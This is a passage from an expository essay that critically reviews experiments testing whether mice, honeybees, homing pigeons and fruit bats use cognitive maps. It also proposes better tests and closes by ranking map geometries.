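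The mouse experiment shows why the record of earlier movements has to be complete and include trips in the opposite direction. The sunburst maze shows why the new paths should be arranged evenly around the old one and why left and right turns in training should balance. The experimenter should also test many pairs of places. *To take or not to take the shortcut* (2018) used a lattice of five corridors crossing five others, with a box at each corner and a goal that moved between the boxes, which allows many different routes.

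To control for dead reckoning, the experimenter has to carry the animal to the starting place, as Cruse and Wehner proposed. In the mouse arena, this would mean taking a trained mouse from its cage to B in a closed box. B would need a mark that the mouse could recognise, and the mouse would need some cue to direction. A mouse that relied on dead reckoning would miss A by the distance between the entrance and B, whereas a mouse that recognised B and could relate it to A would run to A.

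It is harder to learn anything from a failure. People without a light to guide them did no better in Wilson and Wilson's virtual maze than many rats did in the real one, but few would conclude that people cannot form maps. They may not have formed a map of that maze after such short training, or they may have had a map but thought the corridor next to the old route was safer. A rat could fail for similar reasons. A shortcut in a small maze saves only a few seconds, and the new path might be a dead end.

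Failure to take a novel shortcut is stronger evidence against a map if the same animals are hungry, know the goal, and readily take the shortcut once they have explored it. Dudchenko and Grieves came close to this in their third experiment, although they compared different rats. Their result makes it less likely that the rats had a map but disliked the alley. It doesn't rule out a map that the rats would use in an open field, where a shortcut would save more distance.

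## Release experiments with honeybees

A bee that has been carried to its release site cannot use dead reckoning to work out where it is. Suppose our bee has fed at feeder A and is about to fly home, 300 m due west, when an experimenter catches it, carries it in a dark box to release site R at (500, 200) and releases it. If the bee follows its home vector, it will fly 300 m west to (200, 200), where there is no hive. If it recognises its surroundings and uses a map to find the way home, it will fly about 540 m straight to the hive.

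A bee with stored vectors might also set off from R roughly towards home, provided it recognises landmarks there and has associated home vectors with them. A bee that turns until the scene best matches a view it stored while facing the hive might do the same. The last column of the table gives the predictions for a bee whose internal clock is six hours slow. This delay shifts any course steered by the sun about 90° clockwise.

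| What guides the bee | Flight from R | Flight from R with a slow clock |
|---|---|---|
| The home vector from A, and nothing else | 300 m west to (200, 200), then a search | 300 m north to (500, 500), then a search |
| Home vectors tied to familiar landmarks | Roughly homeward wherever it recognises landmarks | About 90° clockwise of homeward |
| View matching | Roughly homeward wherever the scene resembles a view stored facing home | No change |
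| A metric map, with the course held by landmarks | About 540 m to the hive, 22° south of west | No change |

A bee with a map might still fly its home vector first, because it has no reason to suspect that anyone has moved it, and use the map only when the hive fails to appear. From (200, 200) it would then fly 283 m south-west to the hive. A bee without a map could do almost the same if it recognised landmarks at (200, 200) and averaged the home vectors it had stored at A and B. It would fly 250 m and arrive 50 m east of the hive. Both accounts therefore predict a wrong first leg followed by a fairly direct flight home.

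### From vanishing bearings to radar

In 1986 Gould caught bees as they left the hive for a feeder, released them somewhere else and reported that they headed straight for the feeder. In most other early experiments, the released bees usually took the course that would have been right from the place of capture, according to *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, 2014). Fred Dyer reported in 1991 that bees could head for the food from a new site only if they could see landmarks they knew from their usual route. A bee that steered by familiar landmarks would behave like this whether or not it had a map.

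In these studies, observers typically noted a bee's direction as it disappeared from sight, so they knew only how its flight began. Harmonic radar allowed researchers to track the rest of the flight. The bee carries a transponder weighing about 10 mg, which returns the radar signal at twice its original frequency, so the receiver can distinguish the bee from ordinary echoes at distances of up to about 1 km.

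Menzel and his colleagues published the best-known radar experiment in 2005. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (Menzel 2019) describes how a bee taken from a feeder and released elsewhere first flew the distance and direction that would have led home from the feeder. It then searched in loops. Finally it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* reports that about two thirds of the bees flew directly to the hive and one third went by way of the feeder. The bees could not see the hive or the feeder from where they began the final flight, and the skyline varied by less than 2° in height.

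The flights by way of the feeder are harder to explain with home vectors, because a vector that leads home does not lead to the feeder. Cruse and Wehner's simulation needed an extra assumption to reproduce these flights. However, only about 10% of the bees that went by way of the feeder landed there, and none searched around it. The bees may have used the feeder as a waypoint on a map, or they may have flown until they met their familiar route and then followed it home.

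A bee's return to its hive is, by itself, weak evidence of a map-like representation. Pahl, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Scale Homing in Honeybees*, caught bees returning to a hive in Canberra and released them up to 13 km away, about 20 at each site. Some came back from 11 km to the east, but none from beyond 7 km in the other directions. Two mountains stood on opposite sides of the hive, and bees coming from the east could often see Black Mountain beyond the hive. Pahl and colleagues think the bees used the mountains as beacons and possibly matched the whole skyline, because the bees probably did not know the more distant release sites.

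Bees need some experience of an area to fly directly home from it. A bee that has made only one learning flight, also called an orientation flight, can fly directly home from the sector it explored. If researchers release it in a different sector, it searches for a long time and may never return. Menzel reports that foragers in his experiments got home from anywhere within about 500 m of the hive but became lost farther out. These results show that bees learn something about the landscape on their early flights, which could be a map, views of the way home, or home vectors tied to landmarks.

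### Shifting the clock with an anaesthetic

Cheeseman and colleagues tried to rule out stored vectors by slowing the bees' internal clocks. This should mislead a bee that navigates by the sun but not one that navigates by landmarks.

In the summer of 2009, researchers caught bees leaving a feeder at nine in the morning in a large, flat field in Brandenburg. They anaesthetised one group for six hours with isoflurane, which slows or stops the internal clock, while the control bees waited in a similar dark container. They then released both groups at a new site and tracked them by radar.

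In the first experiment, the release site had no prominent landmark, and the skyline rose no more than 2° above the horizon. The control bees first flew at an average heading of 322°, roughly north-west, which was the way home from the feeder. The anaesthetised bees first flew at 24°, a difference of 62° in the direction expected from a slow clock. Both groups then turned and found the hive about equally well.

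In the second experiment, the hive stood beside a row of bushes that the bees could see from the release sites. This time both groups started in nearly the same direction, 271° for the controls and 276° for the shifted bees.

| | Bees that reached the hive | Mean flight time after the first leg | Mean distance after the first leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, controls | 11 of 13 | 140 s | 1,452 m |
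| First experiment, shifted | 19 of 24 | 154 s | 1,687 m |
| Second experiment, controls | 7 of 8 | 95 s | 772 m |
| Second experiment, shifted | 10 of 12 | 173 s | 948 m |

No difference between shifted and control bees in this table was statistically significant. The shifted bees in the first experiment also had the harder task, because their first leg took them over open grass, while the controls reached an irrigation channel that ran past the hive.

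The second experiment adds little to the case for a map. The bees had flown beside the bushes in training, so they could have recognised the row and followed it home. Cheeseman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the bushes may be one feature of a larger integrated memory.

### How much the numbers can bear

In the first experiment, the map hypothesis predicts that the two groups will do equally well. A non-significant difference is poor evidence for this prediction, because a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Cheeseman and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses.

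The first analysis compared no effect with an alternative in which the treatment's effect could range from nothing to stopping almost every bee from getting home. The Bayes factor was 3.54, so the observed number of returns was about three and a half times as probable if the treatment had no effect as it was under the alternative. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now have reason to be about 78% confident that there was no effect. When the alternative was that the treatment reduced the share of bees getting home by at most 20%, the Bayes factor was 1.05, which gives almost no reason to prefer either hypothesis. In the second experiment, the Bayes factors for the same two comparisons were 3.46 and 1.13.

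The counts are evidence against a drastic drop in homing among the shifted bees, but they cannot rule out a moderate effect. In the first experiment, 85% of the controls and 79% of the shifted bees got home. With so few bees, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points in favour of the shifted bees to about 28 points in favour of the controls.

The expected size of the effect depends on how the bee uses its vectors. If it recalled one home vector and flew all of it 62° off course, it would end up about as far from the hive as it started. But if it kept recognising landmarks and recalling new vectors, each 62° off, it would get a little closer with each one and spiral in to the hive on a path about 2.1 times as long as the direct one. From 400 m away, the detour would add about 450 m. The shifted bees flew 235 m farther than the controls on average,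 but with standard errors of 287 m and 108 m for the two groups, the data cannot exclude an extra 450 m.

The tracks are better evidence, because a spiral should look different from a straight flight. Cheeseman and colleagues report that the shifted bees flew towards the hive as accurately as the controls once they had turned. But this claim is based on plots of the tracks, and the paper's main statistical tests cover only how many bees returned, how long they took and how far they flew. Testing the headings on the homeward leg would address the question more directly.

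Bees may also be able to correct a misleading sun compass. According to *The connection between landscapes and the solar ephemeris in honeybees*, bees know how the sun's daily course relates to the landscape, possibly to the entire panorama around them. A bee that used a line of trees to find north could recall a home vector and fly it correctly, no matter how slow its internal clock was. This is less likely in the first experiment because the skyline was low, but it is still possible because the bees could also see patches of grass and clover on the ground.

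The map hypothesis predicts no difference between shifted and unshifted bees only if bees align their maps using features on the ground. The bee in our example located itself from a tower due north and a barn due east, and it took both directions from a compass. If its compass had been off by 62°, it would have placed itself in the wrong spot. If the shifted bees had got lost, a defender of the map hypothesis could therefore have said that they used the sun to orient their maps.

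### The objection from views

Cheung and colleagues pointed out that the experiment tested only one alternative to a map. A bee that matches views needs neither a sun compass nor a stored vector, so a slow clock should not affect it, just as it should not affect a bee with a map. They found it odd to assume that the terrain contains enough information for a bee to work out where it is, but not enough for it to get home without a map.

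To show that views could have helped, they reconstructed the skyline around the field from satellite maps and the two photographs that Cheeseman and colleagues had published. They compared the view from the feeder towards the hive with the view from each of two release sites. At both sites, the best match was close to the direction of the hive. A bee that had stored the one view from the feeder could have turned towards home without knowing where it was.

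This reconstruction used the release sites of the second experiment, where the row of bushes already offers a simple explanation. It does not show what the shifted bees in the first experiment could see when they turned towards home over open grass. Cheung and colleagues say their general point does not depend on the reconstruction's accuracy, and that real bees would have stored many more views, including views of the ground.

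The two sides also disagree about what a bee can see. Menzel argues that a skyline varying by less than 2° is below the resolution of the bee's eye. In the reconstruction, each pixel covers 4° and darkens as trees fill more of it. A low row of trees therefore still darkens the pixels, even though its shape is lost. Menzel replies that nobody has shown that bees can use detail finer than their eyes resolve. Researchers could test this by training bees in an arena to choose a direction from an artificial skyline 1° or 2° high.

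Cheung and colleagues also questioned whether the anaesthetic had worked as intended, suggesting that it might have erased the bees' home vector. The direction predicted for the shifted bees was also the direction of the feeder where they had trained, and at least 8 of the 24 shifted bees in the first experiment flew there first. These bees might have had no home vector left and flown to a familiar place instead. If so, the experiment did not test a sun-based vector under a slow clock.

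Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to Cheung et al*, maintained that the anaesthetic had shifted the bees' clocks. In earlier work, anaesthetised bees had visited a feeder at a different time of day for several days afterwards. This is good evidence that the clock shifts, but the anaesthetic could also erase the home vector. To test this, researchers could anaesthetise bees without shifting their clocks, perhaps by treating them at a time of day when the drug has little effect on the clock, and see whether they still fly the home vector.

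Menzel's broader answer is that bees see the ground from above. He estimates that in most of the radar experiments they flew 3 to 7 m up, where they could see field edges, paths and channels below them. He thinks the shifted bees found their way home using ground features whose positions relative to the hive they had learned.

This is a reasonable answer to explanations based on the skyline alone, but Cheung and colleagues also included the ground in the views a bee could match. A bee might remember how a channel and a patch of clover looked on an earlier flight home, and turn until they looked that way again. To show that the bee uses a map, researchers need evidence that it relates the channel and the clover to places it is not looking at.

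### Bees that had only followed a dance

A waggle dance can direct a bee to a place it has never visited. Researchers using radar have tracked bees that followed a dance to the location it indicated and then flew from there to a feeder they already knew. Jacobs and Menzel report that the likelihood of such shortcuts depends on the effort involved. However, these bees flew out from the hive on their own, so they could have found the feeder without a map, by subtracting their running total of distance and direction flown from the stored vector to the feeder.

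In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a few dancers to visit an unscented feeder 384 m from the hive, 60° east of north. They then caught recruits, bees that had followed these dances, as they left the hive. They released some at the hive and carried others to five sites in the area that bees from this hive had explored, so the carried bees could not use a running total of their own movements to track where they were. The recruits had never fed at the location the dances indicated, so they could not have stored a view or a vector there on an earlier feeding trip.

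If a recruit treats the dance only as a flying instruction, it should fly 384 m in the danced direction from wherever it starts, then search around the place where it ends up, which Wang and colleagues call the virtual feeder. A recruit that has worked out where the food is should be able to correct its course and search around the real feeder.

Most recruits first flew roughly in the direction indicated by the dance, but their later searches often drifted towards the real feeder. More than half the bees from each of the five sites made at least one strong run towards it, as did 82% of those released at the hive. Some bees headed for the virtual feeder, the release site and the real feeder in turn. None of the displaced bees landed at the real feeder, but only 3 of the 47 bees released at the hive did.

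A flight to the danced location is harder to explain with view matching than a flight home, because the bees had no remembered view of food there to match. Stored vectors could explain it if bees can add them. A recruit that recognised a landmark could recall the vector from there to the hive and add the danced vector from the hive to the food. But a bee that could do this from any familiar landmark to any danced location would already have a metric map.

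However, the recruits may not have been heading for the food. The researchers compared how close each bee came to the real feeder and to the virtual one. From the two western release sites, 17% and 28% of bees came closer to the real feeder, compared with 45%, 69% and 94% from the three sites east of the feeder. The hive was also west of these eastern sites, so if bees released there were beginning to drift home, they would tend to come closer to the real feeder than to the virtual one, which was farther east.

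Wang and colleagues also released recruits from a distant hive at two of the sites to see how bees that did not know the area would behave. None of the 35 bees at one site made a strong run towards the real feeder, but 38% of the 43 at the other did, although they could not have known where it was. Some of the runs in the main experiment may therefore have happened by chance. The comparison is also imperfect because most of these bees flew around near the release site and then disappeared. They did not know the way home, so their flights do not show how often a bee drifting towards home would seem to be heading for the food.

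### A road that looked like the dancer's

In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) asked whether a recruit expects to see what the dancer saw. The dancers flew north along a gravel road to their feeder. The researchers released 21 recruits at the hive, 24 beside a similar road farther east, and 21 on grassland 185 m from the second site.

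Every recruit released at the hive first flew in roughly the direction the dance indicated. So did 19 of the 24 released by the other road and 12 of the 21 released on the grass, a difference that was not significant. These last two groups differed more clearly in how they searched. Bees released by the road searched along it and another parallel road, while bees released on the grass stayed mostly near the release site and took less direct paths.

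Wang and colleagues conclude that a recruit uses the dance to recall landscape features along the way, and looks for those features in flight. A simpler possibility is that bees follow any road they come across. The researchers reply that recruits from the distant hive in the 2023 experiment did not follow roads, but those bees barely travelled at all. In a control from the earlier experiment, recruits had followed dances for a feeder that the dancers reached over grassland. When released beside the same eastern road, these bees also extended their searches along it, as well as in the danced direction. The researchers attribute this to the feeder, which stood on that road, but bees that follow any road would have done the same.

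If the recruits did expect a road, the vector in the dance would have reminded them of what lies in that direction from the hive, which would suggest that bees store landscape features together with their positions. Yet the bees released by the eastern road seem to have followed the wrong road. If they had a map, they either hadn't located themselves on it or trusted the dance more than the map.

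### Separating a map from matched views

A better test would make view matching and a map predict different courses from the same spot. The experimenter could use two groups of recruits from one hive. One group would have followed dances for A and the other dances for B, and none of the bees would have visited either feeder. In our landscape, the danced vector is 300 m east for A and 400 m north for B. If the experimenter released the first group at (200, 600) and the second at R, both would end their first leg at (500, 600).

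| Dance followed | Release site | End of the first leg | Course from there to the real feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | (200, 600) | (500, 600) | About 632 m, 18° west of south |
| For B | (500, 200) | (500, 600) | About 539 m, 22° south of west |

Both groups would now see the same landscape and have the same way home. Bees that were only matching views or drifting towards the hive would have no reason to choose different courses after dances for A and B. If bees could place the danced location on a map, the two groups' courses should differ by about 50°. In practice the first legs would scatter, so the experimenter would have to compare bees that had ended up near one another. The landscape would also need enough features for a bee to locate itself.

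An experimenter testing homing bees would have to track each one from its first orientation flight to know which views it could have stored. A computer model could then use those views, including the ground, to predict the bee's heading at many possible release sites. Sites would be useful where the model predicts a wrong heading, for instance because a clump of trees looks like the one near the hive seen from the opposite side. If bees that had never flown near such a site repeatedly flew home from it despite the misleading view, view matching would be a poor explanation. If they took the heading the model predicted, it would be hard to argue that a map was guiding them.

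## Release experiments with pigeons and bats

Pigeons and large bats can carry satellite trackers, so researchers can follow them for tens of kilometres, whereas radar can track a bee for only about one kilometre. Researchers can also release these animals in areas they have almost certainly never visited, where they have no remembered views or stored vectors of nearby places. If researchers tag an animal before it first leaves home, they know every flight it has made.

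### Position first, then direction

Gustav Kramer proposed in 1953 that a homing pigeon first works out where it is relative to home, for instance north-west of its loft, and then uses a compass to find south-east.

Experimenters can disrupt one step and leave the other intact. Jacobs and Menzel report that clock-shifted pigeons released at unfamiliar sites set off in a direction that is wrong by about the predicted angle. These birds have worked out the right direction but misread the compass. The error is much smaller at familiar sites, presumably because the birds can steer by landmarks. Removing a pigeon's sense of smell seems to disrupt the other step, working out the direction home. Wikelski, Dechmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Distant Landmarks Used for Navigation by Homing Pigeons* that pigeons without a sense of smell are poor at homing from unfamiliar sites but do about as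 well as other pigeons from familiar ones.

A pigeon could use smells to work out its position in a place it has never seen if their strength changes steadily across the landscape. Suppose one scent gets stronger by 1 unit for every kilometre north, another gets stronger by 1 unit for every kilometre east, and both measure 50 at the loft. At the release site the pigeon smells 70 units of the first and 40 of the second. It must be 20 km north and 10 km west of home, so it should fly about 22 km on a course 27° east of south. Any two quantities that change in different directions would work, and some researchers have suggested features of the earth's magnetic field.

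A young pigeon could learn part of this without leaving the loft. If the first scent is strongest when the wind blows from the north, the pigeon can associate it with north and later fly south from any place that smells strongly of it. But the pigeon cannot learn from the wind how quickly the scent changes with distance. This fits Jacobs and Menzel's report that pigeons at unfamiliar sites know the direction of home but do not seem to expect a particular distance.

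A bird may know the distance home without knowing what lies in between. Padget, Stanley and colleagues (2019) found in *Shearwaters know the direction and distance home* that these seabirds fail to account for obstacles on the way.

Wikelski and colleagues tested how pigeons navigate when they have a compass but few other cues. They trained ten birds to fly home from two sites near Lake Constance, one 12 km north-west of the loft and the other 17 km north-east. They then released the birds one at a time from a light aircraft, 400 m above the same sites, on days when fog covered the ground and the sun shone above it. When the Alps were also out of sight, the pigeons dropped through the fog within about four minutes, about 0.1 km closer to home than where they started. When they could see the Alps, they flew for about 20 minutes and covered 96% of the distance home.

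The sun and the magnetic field were available on both occasions. Neither could tell a pigeon which site it was above, and home was to the south-east of one and the south-west of the other. Wikelski and colleagues take the failure as evidence that pigeons cannot get their position from the magnetic field. The birds might also have been unwilling to fly with nothing in view. Wikelski and colleagues think this unlikely because the same birds flew on when the mountains were visible, but the sight of the mountains may be what makes a pigeon willing. (The paper also dates the training to 2014 and the fog releases to 2024, although the birds were 12 to 18 months old, so one of the dates is probably a misprint.)

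The pigeons did not need a map to make the successful flights. Each bird had flown home ten times from each site with the Alps in view, and Guilford and Biro report in *Route following and the pigeon's familiar area map* that pigeons typically settle into a fixed route within eight to ten flights. The two sites are about 22 km apart, far enough that the peaks line up differently from each. A pigeon could have turned until the mountains looked as they had on earlier flights from the same site.

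### Hungry pigeons and fed pigeons

A bird could get home just by remembering the smell of its loft and flying to reduce the difference between that smell and the smell around it. Blaser, Dell'Omo and colleagues (2013), in *Testing cognitive navigation in unknown territories*, call this kind of strategy "loftocentric" and tested it by giving pigeons a second destination.

The researchers trained pigeons to fly from their home loft to a food loft 26 to 30 km away, eat there and fly back. Then they drove the birds to unfamiliar sites roughly equally far from the two lofts, fed half of them and released them all, mostly in pairs. A loftocentric bird should head for home whether or not it is hungry. If hungry, it could then follow its usual route to the food loft, but the journey would be about twice as long as flying there directly. If hungry and fed birds leave the same site in different directions,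 each bird must be able to head for more than one goal from there and choose between them according to its hunger.

Blaser and colleagues made four releases in Switzerland and one near Rome. Observers with binoculars noted the direction in which each pair of Swiss birds vanished, and the birds near Rome carried satellite trackers. The team had moved the Swiss birds' lofts 150 km before training began, so that the whole region was new to the birds. Of 69 hungry pigeons, 65 reached the food loft, one went home and three disappeared. Of 62 fed pigeons, 47 reached home, three went to the food loft and 12 disappeared. These 131 results came from only about 79 different birds, because both Swiss groups flew twice.

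Hungry and fed birds left in significantly different directions at every site. The hungry birds were never significantly slower to reach their target, and at one site they were faster (45 vs. 30 km/h). This is evidence that the hungry birds did not detour by way of home.

The Swiss bearings support a map less strongly than the arrivals do. The table shows them in degrees clockwise from north. "Training course" is the direction the birds flew to the same target in training. For the last two sites, it is calculated from the loft positions.

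| Release site | Birds | Direction of target | Training course | Average bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mönchaltdorf | Hungry | 5° | 303° | 347° |
| | Fed | 64° | 123° | 116° |
| Müllheim | Hungry | 253° | 303° | 297° |
| | Fed | 177° | 123° | 128° |
| Ellighausen | Hungry | 132° | 78° | 109° |
| | Fed | 202° | 258° | 183° |
| Schwägalp | Hungry | 12° | 78° | 344° |
| | Fed | 318° | 258° | 279° |

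In four of the eight groups, the average bearing was closer to the training course than to the target. A pigeon could leave on such a course without knowing where it is, using two stored directions, one for when it is hungry and one for when it is full. Blaser and colleagues acknowledge the effect of training at Müllheim but note that it was not consistent. At Schwägalp, for example, the hungry birds left 94° from their training course and only 28° from the direction of the food loft.

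The tracks from Rome are harder to explain by training. The food loft lay at 240° from the release site and the home loft at 181°, while the training course to the food ran north-west. Five of the 11 hungry birds left roughly towards the food loft. The other six flew south at first, as a loftocentric bird would, but turned after 8 to 10 km, still about 20 km from home and over unfamiliar ground. Blaser and colleagues think these six were avoiding Lake Bracciano, which every bird flew around. All 11 hungry birds reached the food loft, and all 12 fed birds reached the home loft.

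All the hungry birds at some stage flew roughly parallel to the direct line from the release site to the food loft. Their average heading on these stretches was 236°, with a 95% confidence interval of 230° to 242°. This excludes 216°, the heading for a bird that was just flying towards the coast. But selecting the stretch of each track that ran parallel to the line makes the average heading more likely to match it.

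The parallel course is also slightly wrong. After flying 10 km south, a bird would need a heading of about 258° to reach the food loft, so a bird that kept checking its position should have turned further west. Blaser and colleagues suggest that pigeons check their position only at intervals. If so, the birds worked out a course at the release site and held it by compass after getting round the lake.

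Blaser and colleagues conclude that the pigeons had a cognitive map, by which they mean that an animal remembers at least two goals and can compute its own position relative to them. They argue that the experiment meets all of Bennett's requirements because the land was unfamiliar, mountains hid the familiar landmarks, and the birds travelled by car.

A simpler account remains possible, in which the pigeon compares the scents at the release site with those it remembers from its goal. Suppose two scents measure 50 and 50 at home, 60 and 20 at the food loft, and 70 and 40 at the release site. Both lofts are about 22 km from the release site. A full pigeon compares the scents there with its memory of home and flies 27° east of south. A hungry pigeon compares them with its memory of the food loft and flies 63° west of south. Each pigeon chooses correctly without having to work out that the food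 loft is 10 km north and 30 km west of home.

This is the same subtraction that Cruse and Wehner's simulated animal performs, except that the pigeon senses its position instead of adding up its own movements. Carrying a bee to a feeder would reveal its reliance on a running total, but a pigeon that smells its position can still locate itself after being carried. To test whether pigeons relate one goal to another, researchers would need a task that depends on the distance between goals. They might train birds to visit several food lofts on one trip and arrange the lofts so that going to the nearest one first makes the whole trip longer.

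### Fruit bats released in the desert

Egyptian fruit bats sleep in caves and fly out at night to eat fruit. Tsoar, Nathan and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale navigational map in a mammal*, tracked 15 of them from a cave in central Israel. The bats flew about 15 km on average to their first feeding tree, almost in a straight line and often past many trees bearing the same fruit. Of 14 bats with data from more than one night, 13 returned to the same tree.

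Such flights could be habitual, so the researchers drove 21 other bats in cloth bags to a desert site 44 km south of the cave, turned each one round several times and let it go. They later detected 16 of these bats in their usual area and recovered ten usable tracks, which were fairly straight. They left out two bats that had stopped for hours at a fruit tree near the release site. Because the bats were driven to the site, they could not track their position by adding up their own movements. They had probably not visited the site before, since none of 38 bats tracked from the same colony had foraged near it, but nobody knew where the released bats had previously been.

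Tsoar and colleagues also tried to control where the bats went. They fed six of the ten and released them late in the night, expecting them to fly to a cave, and five did. They released the other four early and unfed, and all four flew to a fruit tree, as expected. The two groups differed in both hunger and time of release, so either could have determined where the bats went.

This is a weaker test of navigation than the pigeons' choice. From 44 km away, a tree 15 km from the cave is never more than about 20° to one side of it, whereas the pigeons' two lofts were 54° to 76° apart. A bat could set off roughly north in either case and choose between cave and tree once it reached familiar terrain.

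The second set of releases took place in and around a large crater about 80 km from the cave. Bats released at the bottom, where cliffs surrounded them, wandered, and one flew 33.9 km before it got out. Bats released on the rim, 5.6 km away, flew almost straight north. The straightness index (direct distance divided by distance flown) averaged 0.40 for seven bats from inside the crater and 0.88 for four from the rim. Smells, stars and the magnetic field should have been much the same at both places, so Tsoar and colleagues conclude that the bats navigated mainly by distant landmarks.

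Yet all ten bats released inside the crater eventually left it in a northerly direction. Tsoar and colleagues think another cue helped them, perhaps magnetic, celestial or olfactory. The researchers had calculated that no familiar landmark was visible from inside the crater, but they used only the heights that bats reached within 500 m of the release point, so a bat that climbed higher later might have seen one.

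### Shortcuts between trees

Over four years, Toledo, Shohami and colleagues tracked 172 fruit bats in Israel's Hula Valley for a total of 3,449 bat-nights (*Cognitive map-based navigation in wild bats*, 2020). They recorded 9,218 flights, of which 397 were shortcuts, meaning direct flights between two places the bat had previously reached only from elsewhere. The team's account in TheScienceBreaker, *How does the bat find the tree?*, reports that the shortcuts were as straight as other flights. One bat took a new shortcut more than five months after tracking began.

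In these records, a flight counts as new if the bat had not made it while wearing a tag, but an adult bat could have flown the same path before it was tagged. To rule this out, Harten, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world*, tagged 22 young bats before they first left the roost and followed their flights for several months. These bats also took shortcuts, which cannot have been old routes that the researchers had missed.

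However, neither kind of shortcut rules out dead reckoning, which could guide a bat between trees just as it could guide a bee between feeders. The bat would need other cues near the end, since a 5° error over 20 km would put it 1.7 km from the tree. Toledo and colleagues also caught bats and released them at the edge of their foraging area, and these bats returned along new, straight paths. Dead reckoning cannot explain these returns, but the bats may well have known the surrounding skyline.

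*Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre* (2024), a later study in the same valley, favours memory as the explanation over the possibility that bats follow one another. The researchers mapped 13,477 fruit trees there, plus orchards with about 18,000 more. The bats visited only a small subset of these trees and kept returning to the same ones for weeks.

### Steering by a distant skyline

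View matching is a more plausible alternative to a map-like representation for fruit bats than for bees, because bats fly high. At 643 m, the greatest height that Tsoar and colleagues recorded for a foraging bat, the horizon over flat ground is about 90 km away. At 115 m, the greatest height recorded near the desert release site, it is about 38 km away, and hills are visible from even farther. The researchers calculated that many places were visible both from there and from the bats' usual area.

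They propose that a bat triangulates, finding its position from the directions of several landmarks. But a bat could instead turn until the hills and town lights look as they did on earlier flights home. A hill 60 km away shifts by only about 9° when the bat moves 10 km sideways, so a remembered view could remain useful over a very large area. The crater releases do not distinguish between these explanations, because a bat without familiar landmarks could do neither.

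Tsoar and colleagues consider whether a bat might fly towards a distant cue lined up with its tree. They argue that to do this from different starting points, the bat would have to know how several goals and cues lie relative to one another, which is consistent with a map. That holds if the bat computes its course from the landmarks' positions, but a bat with a few separate views for each goal never needs to relate one goal to another.

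TheScienceBreaker answers that an animal following a series of landmarks would probably zigzag, whereas the bats flew straight. That might be true of nearby landmarks, but a bat that kept a distant ridge on its right would not zigzag. Harten and colleagues examined the problem more directly by using a drone to film the panoramas visible to the young bats, but Miller still had doubts about distant beacons.

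*An artificial neural network explains how bats might use vision for navigation* (2022) models how a fruit bat might use what it sees along the way to navigate to its tree, which it cannot see until it is very close. If a network can turn views into headings towards an unseen tree, straight flights to that tree do not require a map.

Releasing bats on the far side of a prominent landmark would be a better test. Suppose a mountain stands north of the cave, and a bat's favourite tree lies to the west. The bat always has the mountain on its right as it flies to the tree. If an experimenter released it north of the mountain, keeping the mountain on its right would take it east, whereas a bat that had located itself on a map would fly south-west. The experimenter would need bats that had never foraged beyond the mountain, and tracking bats from their first flight would help identify them.

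Researchers could also change a landmark. *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing* (2025), a study of Egyptian fruit bats, explains that animals may rely heavily on learned expectations in familiar surroundings, and so make systematic errors when those surroundings change. If the bats use town lights to navigate, darkening one town could show whether they make similar errors on the way to every goal or only on the way to goals they usually approach with that town in view.

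### Homing by echo

Small insect-eating bats can be tested without any view of the skyline. Goldshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic cognitive map-based navigation in echolocating bats*, caught wild Kuhl's pipistrelles, moved them about 3 km and tracked them as they went home. They interfered with the bats' sight, smell and magnetic sense, and found that the bats could still home by echolocation alone, listening for the echoes of their own calls. Bats that could also see did better.

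Echolocation covers only a short distance in a narrow direction, so a blindfolded bat cannot head for a hill beside its roost or compare whole panoramas. It also cannot rely on a running total of its own movements after someone has carried it. It has to recognise something close by, such as a row of trees, from the echoes. An "acoustic map" here is a memory of how places sound and where they are. Avolio's *Echolocation Map Helps Bats Navigate Kilometers in the Dark* describes it as a map of the bat's home range, so the bats probably did not have to find their position in unknown country, as pigeons do.

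Goldshtein and colleagues also built a large-scale model of the echoes available to the bats, which supports the idea that echoes contain enough information for a bat to tell where it is. The model doesn't show how a bat gets home once it has recognised a place. The bat could compute a course from the positions of that place and the roost, recall a stored direction home from that place, or go from one familiar object to the next until it arrived.

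A blindfolded bat could use a stored direction only if it could also tell which way it was facing, perhaps from the line of a hedge or the edge of a wood. If it could, a separate home vector for each familiar place would be enough to guide it home. The bats were all trying to get home, so the experiment does not show whether they could have used the same echoes to head somewhere else. Researchers could test this by letting each bat establish a regular feeding site, then releasing it, either hungry or fed, at places where the feeding site and the roost lie in very different directions.

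## Metric map, graph or predictive map

If a blindfolded bat could head for any of a dozen goals from any place it recognised, it would probably be relating the places to one another, but it would not need a metric map. It might know only which hedge leads to which wood, or it might also know roughly how long each hedge is.

### A ladder of geometries

In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein ranked the known geometries by how much each preserves when a figure is transformed. Warren (2019) uses this ranking in *Non-Euclidean navigation* to describe what an animal might know about space.

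Topology preserves the least. Stretching a map on a rubber sheet unevenly changes distances and angles, but connected places stay connected. Projective geometry also keeps straight lines straight, as in a photograph of a tiled floor taken at an angle. Affine geometry keeps parallel lines parallel as well, and preserves proportions along a line, as in a picture stretched sideways. Euclidean geometry preserves all distances and angles.

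| Geometry | What the animal knows | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | Which places connect | Take a detour along known paths |
| Projective | Also which places lie in line | Expect to pass one place on the straight way between two others |
| Affine | Also which lines are parallel, and proportions along a line | Tell which place is halfway between two others |
| Euclidean | Also distances and angles | Set the right course and distance for a novel shortcut |

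Suppose our bee's map doubles all west-east distances. On the map, feeder A is then at (600, 0) and feeder B is still at (0, 400). The bee can still tell which place is halfway between the feeders, but it sets a course from A to B of 56° west of north instead of 37°, so it misses B.

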